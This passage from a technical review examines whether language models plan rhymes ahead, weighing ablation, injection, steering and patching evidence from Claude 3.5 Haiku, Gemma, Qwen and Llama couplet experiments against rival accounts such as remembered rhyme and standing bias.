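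q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s + y)

where r is the immediate score for y, s + y is the text with y added, and V is the value of everything that could follow:

V(s) = log Σ exp q(s, y′), summed over every possible next token y′

Because V at one step depends on q at the next, V includes all possible continuations up to the end of the text. When y ends the text, there is no V term. Blondel and colleagues also prove that the best possible next-token model fits its training data as well as the best possible energy-based model. Yan and colleagues conclude that training a model to predict the next token in effect trains it to plan whole sequences.

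The proof assumes that the model can represent any function and that training finds the best one. A real model must estimate V from the preceding text alone, and the work needed to compute V exactly grows exponentially with length. Blondel and colleagues show that if no next-token score is wrong by more than ε, the two distributions over sequences differ by at most 2Tε in KL divergence, where T is the maximum length, so the guarantee weakens as T grows. They checked the theory only on tiny artificial models.

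They offer their result as a reply to Bachmann and Nagarajan, who argued in 2024 that next-token training is short-sighted. They argue instead that the objective rewards looking ahead but its optimum is hard to reach. Hanna and Ameisen describe one reason a real model might not reach it. During training, a model that fails to predict "an" is still given the correct "an" before its next prediction, so it never has to continue from its own mistake. Couplets may also create little pressure to plan if most openings leave some rhyme available. The task seems to matter too. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on next-token prediction carried information about distant tokens in one task, but in another that information faded steadily after the next few tokens.

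If accurate prediction is already planning, the couplet experiment adds little evidence on whether Claude 3.5 Haiku plans, because Haiku's ability to write good couplets would be most of the evidence needed. The experiment would still be valuable for showing how the model estimates what lies ahead, because the theorem concerns probabilities and not the mechanism that produces them. The theorem would hold for a giant table of correct probabilities, or for a model in which V was only a number that favoured promising openings, with no representation of "rabbit". The experiment found that Haiku represents particular words at the line break, which nobody could have predicted from the theorem.

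### Can a fixed amount of computation plan?

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues use a much more demanding idea of planning. A planner must know what actions are available, what each requires and what it changes. It must then assemble them into a sequence that works, even when a step towards one goal interferes with another. The researchers argue that language models often supply the knowledge without assembling the actions into a working sequence. For instance, a model can produce a plausible outline for a wedding whose conflicts go unnoticed because nobody carries it out.

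In the researchers' tests, GPT-4 solved 34% of block-stacking problems, but only 4% after they disguised the names of the objects and actions, which suggested that it was recalling familiar plans. GPT-4 is now long out of date, but the researchers also make an argument that doesn't depend on its scores. They write that a system that spends constant time on each token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". Their example is deciding whether a theorem follows from a set of statements in first-order logic. No procedure can settle every such question within a fixed time, yet a model asked to reply yes or no does so as quickly for hard cases as for easy ones.

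Noci, Bachmann and colleagues argue in *Thinking into the Future* that having to commit to one token at every step prevents a model from first exploring several plausible continuations. On this view, planning would mean comparing alternatives before choosing between them.

The constant-time argument shows that a single pass through a model can't solve every planning problem, but it doesn't rule out solving small ones. A model could compare two rhyme words within a single pass. It also makes a new pass for each token of the line, and each pass can use activations from earlier ones. Maar and colleagues similarly reply that people have limited planning abilities too but still plan ahead when they speak, and that fairly simple programs had already produced passable rhymed verse.

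The couplet evidence doesn't fully meet this more demanding standard. Claude 3.5 Haiku held two alternatives, "rabbit" and "habit", but to show that it compared them, researchers would need evidence that it considered how a line might reach each word and favoured the one that worked better. Its switch to "habit" when they suppressed "rabbit" isn't enough, because a model that simply used whichever word was more active would also switch. Researchers have looked for this kind of comparison mainly in networks that play games, where they can work out the right plan independently.

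Hanna and Ameisen similarly describe planning as reasoning about which actions will achieve a goal, but their two conditions don't require a model to consider more than one route to that goal. A model that had learned to go straight from "rabbit" to "like a starving" would meet both without considering another route.

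## What can removing or inserting a concept prove?

If Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a representation of "rabbit" at the newline position to write its couplet, removing that representation should change the line, and inserting "green" should change it in a different and predictable way. Removing a representation (ablation) tests whether it is necessary on this prompt, meaning that the model would have written something else without it. Inserting one (injection) tests whether it is sufficient, meaning that adding it is enough to produce a particular output. A representation can be necessary but not sufficient, or the reverse, so neither experiment can replace the other.

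### What would the model have written without "rabbit"?

An experimenter can rerun a language model on the same prompt with only one thing changed, so necessity is easier to test in a model than in people or animals. But Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that the usual experiment doesn't establish necessity. Most studies report an average effect over many prompts, while necessity concerns what would have happened on a single prompt. The answer also depends on what the experimenter holds fixed and what replaces the removed representation.

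The simplest replacement for an activation is a vector of zeros, but *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that zero is an arbitrary value and can take a model far from its usual states. Using an average over many prompts, or the activation from another prompt, keeps the model closer to normal and erases only the information that varies among those prompts. For example, averaging the newline activation over couplets that all rhyme with "habit" would blur the choice of word but keep the sound, while averaging over couplets with many different rhymes would blur both. If the model still wrote "rabbit" as often with the same-rhyme average, the newline would probably be supplying a sound and not a word.

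Zero is a more natural value for a single feature, because a feature is inactive on most text. Pushing the feature below zero does more than remove it. Suppose the "rabbit" feature adds 2d to the model's state, where d is the feature's direction. Setting the feature to zero subtracts 2d, while setting it to minus its original value subtracts 4d and leaves −2d. This never happens on ordinary text, because these features are always zero or positive. Words that d promotes become less likely than if the feature had been inactive, and words that d discourages become more likely. A model with no plan might therefore avoid "rabbit" simply because the intervention directly suppresses the word.

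If the output changes only when the feature is set below zero, the feature may capture just part of a mechanism, as Anthropic's researchers suspect, so that some of the "rabbit" concept remains at zero. But the result would be the same if the model hardly depended on the feature. Reporting the effects at zero and at each negative strength would help readers judge which explanation is more likely.

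### Backup routes can hide a real dependence

A line can depend on a representation and still survive its removal. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an OR gate, whose output is on when at least one of its two inputs is on. Removing one input changes nothing as long as the other stays on. An AND gate needs both inputs, so removing either one turns the output off, and if both are missing, restoring only one doesn't turn it back on. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) combines interventions that break a behaviour with interventions that restore it to distinguish between these arrangements.

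Some backups start working only when another part of the model fails. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads, the separate units in an attention layer, that take over a task when an experimenter disables the heads that normally do it. In one study they cite, the backup heads compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. The remaining 30% was still large enough to see, but it understated how much the original heads normally contributed.

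In the carrot couplet, one possible backup is "habit", which was active alongside "rabbit". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" alone, the last word changed but the line still rhymed. An experimenter who measured only whether the line rhymed would have concluded that the "rabbit" feature wasn't necessary. There may be other backups, because attribution graphs show only active features and would miss a word that "rabbit" was suppressing.

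The first line is the other backup, because every later token can still attend to "grab it". If ablation removes the plan at the newline, the model could choose a rhyme again at a later token. Ablation might then have no effect on the output even though the model had planned, so a negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one.

Redundancy can also cause a search that tests one part at a time to miss parts that matter. In the open model Gemma-3-27B, *Where's the Plan?* replaced the whole activation at the newline with one from a poem with a different rhyme, and at the best layer 63% of the new lines took the other poem's rhyme. Replacing the output of any single attention head had no measurable effect, and replacing the outputs of the three heads that attended most strongly from the newline to the rhyme word had little. Replacing the top five redirected 46% of lines. When fewer heads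 were replaced, the others presumably still supplied the original rhyme.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a related result for an idealized model. If several parts each carry enough information to change a decision, patching any one of them can change it, but removing any one may not. Both experiments are correct, even though their results seem to contradict each other.

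### Injection shows what a model can use

Sufficiency is easy to show close to the output. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the next position, where a neuron responds to the combination of "Nobel" and "Peace". Restoring the neuron's value is enough to bring back "Prize". The model normally needs the head too, but the restored value already reflects what the head copied. Adding "green" just before the last word could likewise make almost any model write "green", whether or not it plans. Jacopin found that in small open models an injected word had an effect almost only at the last token before the rhyme. Injecting the word several words earlier is a harder test, since the model has to carry it forward and use it.

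Removing or inserting a concept may also put the model in a state it never reaches by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect with several common methods, and notes that Lindsey and colleagues multiplied some features by up to 15. In one of those experiments, Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the opposite of "small", and the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms. The swap began to work when the synonym features were at about four times their natural strength.

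Even a modest injection can combine values that don't naturally occur together. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a circle of radius r that contains all of a model's natural states. The horizontal coordinate of the circle's rightmost point and the vertical coordinate of its top point each occur naturally, but together they give a point r√2 from the centre, outside the circle. Similarly, injecting "green" after "grab it" gives the model the sound of "it" and a planned word that doesn't rhyme with "it", a combination that should seldom occur when the model is writing couplets normally.

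Some departures don't matter. If a later layer multiplies the state h by a matrix W, adding a vector δ for which Wδ = 0 doesn't change the product. Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless when it has no bearing on the claim being tested, and pernicious when, for example, it activates a hidden pathway that the model doesn't use on ordinary text. Such a pathway can even produce the answer the experimenter expected.

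Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built such cases on purpose by adding hidden pathways to four language models, including GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B. The models' tasks were to choose a verb that agreed with its subject and to choose between "he" and "she". The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt unless an intervention pushed the model outside its normal range. Switching the pathways off showed which successful interventions had relied on them.

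Liu and Chen found that an obvious safeguard, measuring how far each altered state lay from its nearest natural neighbours, identified the false successes on the pronoun task less well than guessing would have. Interventions they had trained to produce the intended answer were especially prone to false successes. For the three more detectable types of hidden pathway, 81–100% of these interventions' successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on the planted pathway.

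This shows that false successes are possible, but the researchers had put the pathways there themselves. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons working outside their normal range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% for one specially restricted method on the verb task. These figures may be too low, because the check can miss pathways in which each neuron stays within its usual range and only the combination is unusual. Nobody trained the "green" injection to succeed as Liu and Chen trained theirs, but an experimenter who tries many strengths and layers and keeps the best is also selecting for success, regardless of how the intervention produces it.

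Joshi and colleagues say an injected direction provides a "control handle". It lets the experimenter change the output, which is useful in itself, but researchers need further evidence to show that the model normally uses the same direction for the same purpose.

### Swaps, positions and downstream effects

Some of that evidence can come from a swap, in which the experimenter removes one concept and inserts another. Damage to the model could easily make "rabbit" disappear, but it is unlikely to put "green" in its place. A swap therefore tests a more specific prediction than an ablation does. It doesn't show which step caused the change, so researchers should also report the effects of the removal and the insertion separately. They can estimate the effect of general disturbance by adding a random change of the same size in the same place, a control that *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block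 Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) applies to a vision model.

A swap is most convincing when the new output differs from the concept inserted. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". When they replaced its features for Texas with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". Only making the model more likely to say "California" would not have had this effect, because the model had to work out the capital from the new state. In the couplet, the experimenter injects "green" and then looks for "green", so the evidence comparable to "Sacramento" is a change in the earlier words that makes "green" fit.

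Another check is to inject the concept at different positions. In the carrot couplet, injecting "green" had an effect only at the newline. But Anthropic's method holds attention fixed during these interventions, so information can travel only along routes that the model was already using on that text. If the last position wasn't attending to "hunger", for example, an injection at "hunger" had little chance of reaching the last position. The test is good evidence that the model reads the information from the newline, but it doesn't show what the model uses the information for. A feature at the newline could still make "green" more likely at every step of the line.

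Researchers can also check whether later features respond as the proposed mechanism predicts. In the Dallas example, suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged. General damage would probably have weakened both. For the couplet, suppressing "rabbit" at the newline should weaken the features for comparison phrases that lead to "like a" and the later features that promote "rabbit" as the next word. If suppression changed the last word but not the comparison features, the "rabbit" representation would be affecting the ending without helping to prepare for it.

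Hanna and Ameisen tested for an intermediate step in their accountant example. They strengthened or removed the "accountant" features while freezing all the others, so the change could only affect the output directly. The change then had a much weaker effect on the choice between "a" and "an". This suggests that the "accountant" features work partly through other features, such as those for choosing an article.

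These checks depend on how well the features describe the model. A transcoder can match a model's activations while computing them in a different way. On a sample of 20 prompts, Anthropic's researchers removed features and measured the effects on other features. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influences shown in their graphs. Predictions of an intervention's effects were reasonably good a few layers later but much worse after many layers. A correct prediction about the comparison features would support the proposed mechanism, but a wrong one could be due to a fault in the transcoder.

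### Stating the assumptions behind a causal claim

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers who make causal claims about a model's internals should state the assumptions behind those claims in a separate section, test at least one, and explain how their conclusions would change if one failed. Their slogan, "Validation is not identification", means that an experiment may confirm that an intervention changes the output without establishing why.

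They read ten papers and found no such section in any of them. A larger check of 30 papers also found none, but the two people who classified those papers saw only titles and abstracts, so they couldn't tell what the main text contained. They also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions. Joshi and colleagues reached a similar view by examining 186 claims from 50 papers. They judged that about half the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence.

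According to Lin and Liu, activation patching assumes that the parts under study include every relevant route, that the patch doesn't activate a dormant route, and that the chosen measure captures the behaviour of interest. All three assumptions apply to the couplet. "Habit" and the first line are other routes, an unnatural injection may activate a dormant one, and a line ending in "green" is a good measure of planning only if nothing else would make it end that way. Using features also assumes that the dictionary divides the model's activity into the units the model uses. As evidence against this, Lin and Liu cite sparse autoencoders trained on the same model, where about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one.

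### Five accounts of a couplet

The assumption about the measure is the hardest to defend, because improvisation and at least three other accounts could explain some of the same results as planning:

- **Remembered rhyme.** The model keeps the sound of the first line's last word and picks a match late.
- **Standing bias.** An injected concept only makes its word more likely at every later step.
- **Next-token capture.** An intervention changes only the word written immediately after it.

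Standing bias and next-token capture describe the effect of an intervention, not how the model writes without one. Either could occur in a model that improvises or in one that remembers a rhyme.

The last column of the table refers to a test that needs no access to the model's features. The experimenter takes a second line the model has written, deletes its last word, removes the first line and any intervention, and lets the model finish the second line again. Without the first line, the model can no longer look up the rhyme, so the ending depends on the words that remain.

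| Account | Probe at the newline | Ablation at the newline | Injection at the newline | Words in between | Last word when re-completed without the first line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Identifies the coming word, not just its sound | Another word ends the line, unless a backup restores the old one | The injected word ends the line | Change to suit the new ending, if the model also plans backward | The planned word often returns, if the model also plans backward |
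| Improvisation | Finds only what the first line already suggests | No effect on the ending | Probably no effect, though the model may follow a word it would never have placed there itself | No change | The old word returns only if the line happens to suggest it |
| Remembered rhyme | Identifies the sound but not the word | Removing the sound may spoil the rhyme; removing one word does nothing | A new sound leads to any word that has it | No change | A sensible word that seldom rhymes with the first line |
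| Standing bias | No prediction | A suppressed word becomes rarer throughout the line | The injected word becomes more common throughout the line, including at the end | May include the injected word or related words | The injected word returns only if related words suggest it |
| Next-token capture | No prediction | At most, the first word changes | The injected word opens the line, and the ending stays as it was | Follow from the new first word | No tendency towards the injected word |

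### Working through "rabbit" and "green"

The "rabbit" feature at the newline doesn't distinguish the accounts very well by itself, because the carrot in the first line could activate it even if the model hadn't yet processed the rhyme. The "habit" feature is more informative, since habits have little to do with carrots and the feature is probably active because of the word's sound. Together, the two features show that the model had gone from a sound to particular words before the second line began. A model that only stored the rhyme wouldn't need to do this, but it might do so without using those words to write the line.

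Suppressing "rabbit" left the first three words of the line unchanged but altered it from "like" onwards. This counts against next-token capture, which should have affected the first word. It also counts against improvisation and remembered rhyme, because under either account a word feature at the newline should not influence the middle of the line. Standing bias is harder to exclude. If the feature represents small animals as well as the word "rabbit", pushing it below zero could make "like a starving" less likely when the model reaches that point in the line.

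In the graph for "like", the path from "rabbit" to the comparison features is better evidence of planning than a path to another word about animals would have been. A bias towards rabbits might favour words such as "fur" or "burrow", but "like a" has no special connection with rabbits. It lets the line end with a noun.

The results are clear evidence against remembered rhyme as an explanation of the injections' effect. If the "rabbit" feature had carried only a sound, the new lines should have ended in "habit" about as often as in "rabbit". The only published line that did not end in the injected word ended in "hare", which shares the meaning of "rabbit" but not its sound. Next-token capture does not explain the effect either, because none of the published lines begins with the injected word.

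Those lines don't rule out standing bias. "Green" is easy to add to the end of a phrase, as in "wet and green" or "vibrant and green", so a bias that lasted through the whole line could produce such endings without the model preparing for them. Such a bias should also put "green" in the middle of some lines, but Lindsey and colleagues report only how often the word came last. They don't report re-completing the lines either. A reader who saw only "Who loved to chat like a" might well expect "parrot". "Upon the meadow's verdant" suggests "green", but a standing bias could also have produced "meadow" and "verdant", because both words are associated with "green". Re-completion can therefore show that a line leads to its last word without showing that the model chose the earlier words for that purpose.

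The injections also do not rule out that the model normally improvises, since they show only that it follows a word placed at the newline. In the carrot couplet, the features that were already active and the effects of removing them are better explained by planning than by the other four accounts, though standing bias is the hardest of those four to dismiss.

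## Is the model planning a word or remembering a rhyme?

The most common rhyme experiment on open models may not distinguish planning a word from remembering a rhyme. Researchers change the activation at the last word of a couplet's first line, and the model ends the second line with a different rhyme. But that activation records which word the model has just read and how it sounds, so changing it may amount to retyping the word. If an experimenter retyped the first line to end in "light" instead of "wing", a model that can rhyme would end the second line in a word like "night". This would not be evidence of planning, because the model would only be following a different prompt.

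Even if the change causes the new rhyme, the model may not have chosen the rhyming word in advance. It may have kept only a sound, such as "-ight", and picked a word to match it near the end of the line. This remembered-rhyme objection is strongest when the change is in an early layer, where the activation contains little besides the word itself. It is weaker at the newline position, because a line break has no sound of its own and any rhyme information there must have come from somewhere else.

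### How a model can look up a rhyme late

A model can use the sound of an earlier word without planning. In *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025) found this in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model. They asked it for a list of words that rhyme with a given word. The rhyme comes next in this task, so the model doesn't need to compose a line or prepare for a later word.

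They first trained a probe on the model's embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. The probe identified the sounds in about 96% of single-token words, compared with 42% when they trained it on random embeddings. It also gave them a direction for each sound, which they used to change a word's vowel:

new embedding = E + c(μ − ξ)

Here E is the word's embedding, ξ is the direction for its own vowel, μ is the direction for another vowel, and c sets the strength. Applying this edit to "leet" and raising c moved the model's suggestions from words with the vowel of "leet" to words with the vowel of "let". An experimenter can therefore redirect a rhyme in a task that requires no planning.

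McLaughlin and colleagues also looked for the part of the model that carries a word's sound to the position where the rhyme is due. They patched activations between a prompt about "clean", for which the model output "keen", and one about "track", for which it output "back". One attention head had the largest average effect, 0.48 on a scale where 1 is a complete switch. The next largest was 0.19. From the rhyme position, this head attends to the original word and promotes tokens that sound like it, even in other scripts. The researchers call it a "phoneme mover head" (a phoneme is a unit of speech sound).

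Hanna and Ameisen traced a similar process in couplets. Given "Fury burns where calm once stayed", Qwen-3 14B wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The model showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. Partway through, features that mark the approaching end of a line of verse became active and made the model attend back to the end of the first line. Features for the "-ayed" sound then became active in the second line and stayed active until the model wrote a rhyming word. The model represents such a sound with one feature for the vowel and another for the final consonant.

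Hanna and Ameisen tested the sound features by multiplying those at the end of the first line by −3 and adding those from a couplet with a different rhyme at seven times their normal strength. In the larger models, up to about 40% of the new lines took the new rhyme. This is a substantial effect, given that Qwen-3 14B normally rhymes about 60% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen call it forward planning, which fits their definition if a sound counts as a concept. But the remembered-rhyme account predicts the same mechanism, in which the sound stays at the end of the first line until the model retrieves it.

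### Steering the rhyme in 23 models

Maar and colleagues ran the widest test of rhyme steering, on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma2, Gemma3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. Nearly all the models come in both a base version and a version trained further to follow instructions. The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme families, such as "-ing" and "-ight". They kept 20 lines per family for testing and estimated steering vectors from the rest.

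Each vector is 1.5 times the difference between a model's average activations for two rhyme families. The researchers estimated a separate vector for every layer at each of two positions, the last word of the first line and the newline. They tested 20 pairs of families and, for each pair, sampled 50 second lines for each of the 20 test lines, using the layer and position where steering worked best. Their main measure, the redirect rate, is the share of generated lines that end in the rhyme they tried to impose.

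Steering at the last word worked in all the models, usually in the lower layers. In most of them, the redirect rate was close to the model's rhyming rate without steering. It was much lower only in the base versions of Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhyme poorly even when they aren't steered.

The vector probably carries a sound rather than a piece of spelling. Maar and colleagues considered whether spelling could explain the vector's success, which would be possible if all the words in a rhyme family ended in the same token. But between 51% and 72% of the rhyming words, depending on the model family, are single tokens, and the longer ones often end in different tokens. The results also hardly changed when they kept only the first lines whose last word is a single token in every model.

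That doesn't answer the remembered-rhyme objection. In the most capable models, a few example lines, or even a single pair, were enough to produce an effective vector. A vector from a single pair is largely the difference between the model's representations of two words, so adding it in an early layer nearly replaces one word with the other.

The newline results are harder to explain this way, but most models didn't show the effect. Steering at the newline worked well only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, in both their base and instruction-trained versions. Even in these models, it was slightly less effective than steering at the last word. The researchers suggest that some information about the old rhyme passes directly from the last word to the second line, bypassing the newline.

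An experiment on Gemma3 27B supports this. The model could no longer rhyme well when the researchers blocked attention to both the last word and the newline, but it still could when they blocked only one. The newline must therefore hold enough information for a rhyme, although it isn't the only source.

### Two heads that carry the rhyme

Maar and colleagues then looked at how the instruction-trained Gemma2 9B uses this information when writing the second line. After "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", the model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When a vector at the newline steered it towards "-ain", it preferred "sun and rain" to "every trick". They then ran the model without the vector, but replaced the outputs of two attention heads, one in layer 30 and one in layer 31, with their outputs from the steered run. This recovered 89% of the shift towards "sun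 and rain". Across the four couplets they analysed, it recovered between 59% and 93%.

The two heads attend only to the last word of the first line and to the newline. They do so at every token of the second line, but significantly affect the next word only at some points, usually late in the line. MLPs in layers 30 to 39 then turn what the heads have copied into predictions of particular words.

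These heads have much the same function as the phoneme mover head in Llama. They attend to the rhyme whenever the model writes a word, which suggests that the model keeps using the rhyme as a constraint. But a strict remembered-rhyme account does not easily explain "sun and rain", because the heads had already changed the model's choice at "every", before the rhyming word was due. At the least, Gemma2 9B uses the sound early enough to affect a short phrase. The researchers used a separate measure, based on re-completing lines, to test whether such changes help the line reach its rhyme.

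### One multiplier, very different lengths

Jacopin criticizes the comparison between models because the same multiplier can produce steering vectors of very different lengths. In a partial replication on three models, the steering direction had a length of 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B, 11.5 in Llama 3.2 3B and 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B. A multiplier of 1.5 therefore adds a vector of length 6 in Llama 3.2 1B and one of length 174 in Gemma 2 2B. Steering reduced the share of rhyming lines from 60% to 30% in Llama 3.2 3B, but in Gemma 2 2B, steering with a multiplier of 1.0 raised it by 20 percentage points.

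The lengths alone don't show that one model was steered more strongly than another, because ordinary activations also differ in size between models. Maar and colleagues point out that a difference between averages has a natural scale. A multiplier of 1 always moves the average state for the old rhyme exactly onto the average for the new one, however far apart they are. Jacopin also steered at a fixed depth, four-fifths of the way through each model, while the original study picked the best layer, which for the last word was usually an early one. The replication therefore doesn't show that the original results were wrong.

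The criticism is more serious for the models in which newline steering failed. A vector 1.5 times the natural difference may have been too weak for them. Activation patching avoids this problem because it has no multiplier.

### Probing and patching fourteen models

Ma and Rui took this approach in *Where's the Plan?*. They compared what a probe can read at the newline with what the model uses, in fourteen models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families with up to 70 billion parameters.

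The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets on varied subjects. They removed the second lines, had each model write its own, and recorded the activations. They trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the word that would end the second line, and tested them on the other 200. As a control, they trained similar probes on general text to predict tokens at increasing distances ahead, using 1,000 passages for training and 200 for testing. Accuracy on general text fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens ahead, the probes did about as well as a guess based only on how common each token is.

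In the couplets, the rhyming word also comes about eight tokens after the newline on average, but probes at the newline predicted it far better. In the largest models, they did much better than probes at the first words of the second line, even though those words are closer to the rhyme. This gap in accuracy grew with model size, from 0.11 in Gemma-3 1B to 0.38 in Gemma-3 27B. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, it was clear in the largest models but indistinguishable from zero in those with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

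The general-text control shows that later words aren't always this easy to predict. But a probe could succeed without finding a word the model has already chosen, because the rhyme alone narrows the possibilities. A probe that detects "-ight" can predict "night" or "light" and will often be right, especially when it is allowed five guesses, as in one of the main measures.

Ma and Rui therefore turned to patching, with five pairs of first lines. In one pair, the children "laughed in bliss" or "laughed in joy". The others contrast "doom" with "dread", "dark" with "night", "grief" with "pain" and "fright" with "fear". The two words in each pair are close in meaning but don't rhyme, so a patch between them mainly changes the sound. The listed prompts also supply the first words of the second line, such as "until they all", so the experiment can't show whether the patch affects how the line opens.

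The researchers copied the activation from one prompt into the other, at one position and one layer at a time, and sampled 20 completions for each pair. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word worked well in the early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30. Patching the newline began to work at about the same depth. It peaked in layer 33 at the 63% mentioned earlier, with redirect rates from 40% to 90% across the five pairs. Ma and Rui call this a "handoff", in which the newline takes over from the last word in determining the rhyme at about layer 30. In every other model, patching the newline had little or no effect at any layer.

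They also patched all the layers at one position at once. The table gives the percentage of lines that took the new rhyme.

| Model | Last word patched | Newline patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15 | 2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 42 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 53 | 2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 63 | 7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37 | 1 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 78 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85 | 67 |
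| Llama-3 1B | 59 | 2 |
| Llama-3 3B | 87 | 0 |
| Llama-3 8B | 79 | 0 |
| Llama-3 70B | 75 | 2 |

Disruption alone doesn't explain the last-word effect. When the researchers replaced the activation with zeros, or with one from an unrelated sentence about the weather, almost no lines switched to the new rhyme. They ran these two controls only at the last word. They also repeated the newline experiment with steering vectors built as in the earlier study. Gemma-3-27B reached redirect rates of 0.85 to 0.95 between layers 30 and 40, while newline steering still had no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Patching and steering led to the same conclusion for these three models, so a badly chosen multiplier probably doesn't explain the failures.

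The published examples also illustrate the remembered-rhyme objection. For each pair, Ma and Rui print one line that switched to the new rhyme, such as "until they all became a toy". All five lines came from patches at the last word, four of them in the first three layers. At that depth, the state copied from "joy" can hardly contain more than the word's identity. The "toy" line would have ended in much the same way if the prompt had contained "joy".

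The two studies largely agree in their measurements but draw different conclusions. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal and begins at a billion parameters, whereas Ma and Rui find a planning site at the newline in only one of fourteen models. Both studies can redirect the rhyme from the last word in most models, and both can do so from the newline in Gemma-3-27B but not in Qwen3 or Llama. They disagree over whether the last-word result counts as planning. If the remembered-rhyme objection is right, it doesn't, and most of the 23 models provide no evidence of planning unless the words in between show something more.

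But a model might use the newline even if patching it fails. The old rhyme is still available at the last word, and a model that reads both positions might follow the old rhyme instead of the patched one. Patching the newline while blocking attention to the last word would show whether models such as Qwen3-32B can use the newline at all.

### Does the newline hold a word or a sound?

Even in Gemma-3-27B, the newline may hold only a copy of the first line's sound. The model would then be remembering the rhyme in a different place. This is plausible given how the information reaches the newline.

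Ma and Rui ranked the attention heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly they attend from the newline to the last word. The top three, one in layer 30 and two in layer 28, gave that word between 95% and 99% of their attention. To isolate this route, the researchers first ran the original prompt with only the last word's activation replaced, and saved what each head sent to the newline. They then ran the unaltered prompt and inserted the saved outputs of the top five heads, all in layers 28 and 30. This redirected 57% of lines, which was 90% of the effect of replacing the whole newline state. Inserting the outputs of randomly chosen heads, or of heads that attend to the comma, redirected none.

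The researchers also replaced the outputs of MLPs at the newline, and this never produced the new rhyme. MLPs do much of the converting of one kind of information into another, so if Gemma-3-27B turned a sound into a particular word at the newline, we would expect replacing their outputs to have some effect. The result fits a simpler account in which five heads copy the sound across. But it isn't conclusive, because the heads were still delivering the old sound during this test and may have outweighed the altered MLPs. The model could also have chosen a word while processing the end of the first line, in which case the heads would be copying that choice.

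In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, Lindsey and colleagues found features for the rhyme sound at "it" and for the words "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline. The model had turned the sound into candidate words between those two positions.

Maar and colleagues found a sparse autoencoder feature in layer 20 of Gemma2 9B that responds to words rhyming with "night". In a sample of 100 couplets with that rhyme, the feature was systematically active at the newline after the first line but not at the newline after the second. Both lines end in an "-ight" word, so the feature should have been active at both newlines if it only reflected the preceding sound. The model seems to carry the sound forward only where another rhyme is due. A comparable feature in Llama 3.1 8B isn't noticeably active at the newline, which matches the failure of newline steering in that model.

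So Gemma2 9B prepares for a rhyme in some sense, but this feature responds to a family of words. The researchers also steered the model with it. At the newline after "In silence, the strongest hearts sometimes softly weep", they added this feature's direction and subtracted that of a feature for "-eep", and 832 of 1,000 lines ended in the "-ight" rhyme. The five they print end in "night", "bright", "night", "light" and "might".

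The newline comes before the second line begins, so its altered state was the same for all five lines. If that state had fixed one word, all five should have ended in it. Their different endings suggest that the model had a sound to match and chose the word later, although a state that held several candidate words could also produce this variety. The five unsteered comparison lines all end in "keep". The model may have chosen that word in advance, but few other "-eep" words would suit the line, so it could also have reached "keep" without planning to.

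Hanna and Ameisen occasionally found features in Qwen-3 14B that promote a specific rhyme word before the model writes it, such as "night" just before the phrase "in the night". In most of the couplets they examined, the model relied on features for sounds instead.

### Swapping two words that rhyme

Switching rhyme families can't show whether the model is planning a word or remembering a rhyme, because the ending should change in either case. All of Ma and Rui's pairs use two different rhyme families, as do the 20 pairs in the study of 23 models. Both studies also count any word in the new family as a success.

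Swapping two words from the same rhyme family is a better test, because the sound stays the same. Suppose a model tends to end a line in "light" and the experimenter changes the newline state to favour "night". If the newline state held only the sound "-ight", there would be nothing to change, and "light" should remain as common as before. If it held a chosen word, "night" should replace "light". The experimenter has to count exact words, because a score for the rhyme family would be the same in both cases.

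Lindsey and colleagues came close to this test when they suppressed "rabbit" and the model ended the line with "habit". Both words rhyme with "grab it", so losing the rhyme sound can't explain the change. This is the best evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku's newline state distinguishes between words, but it comes from one couplet.

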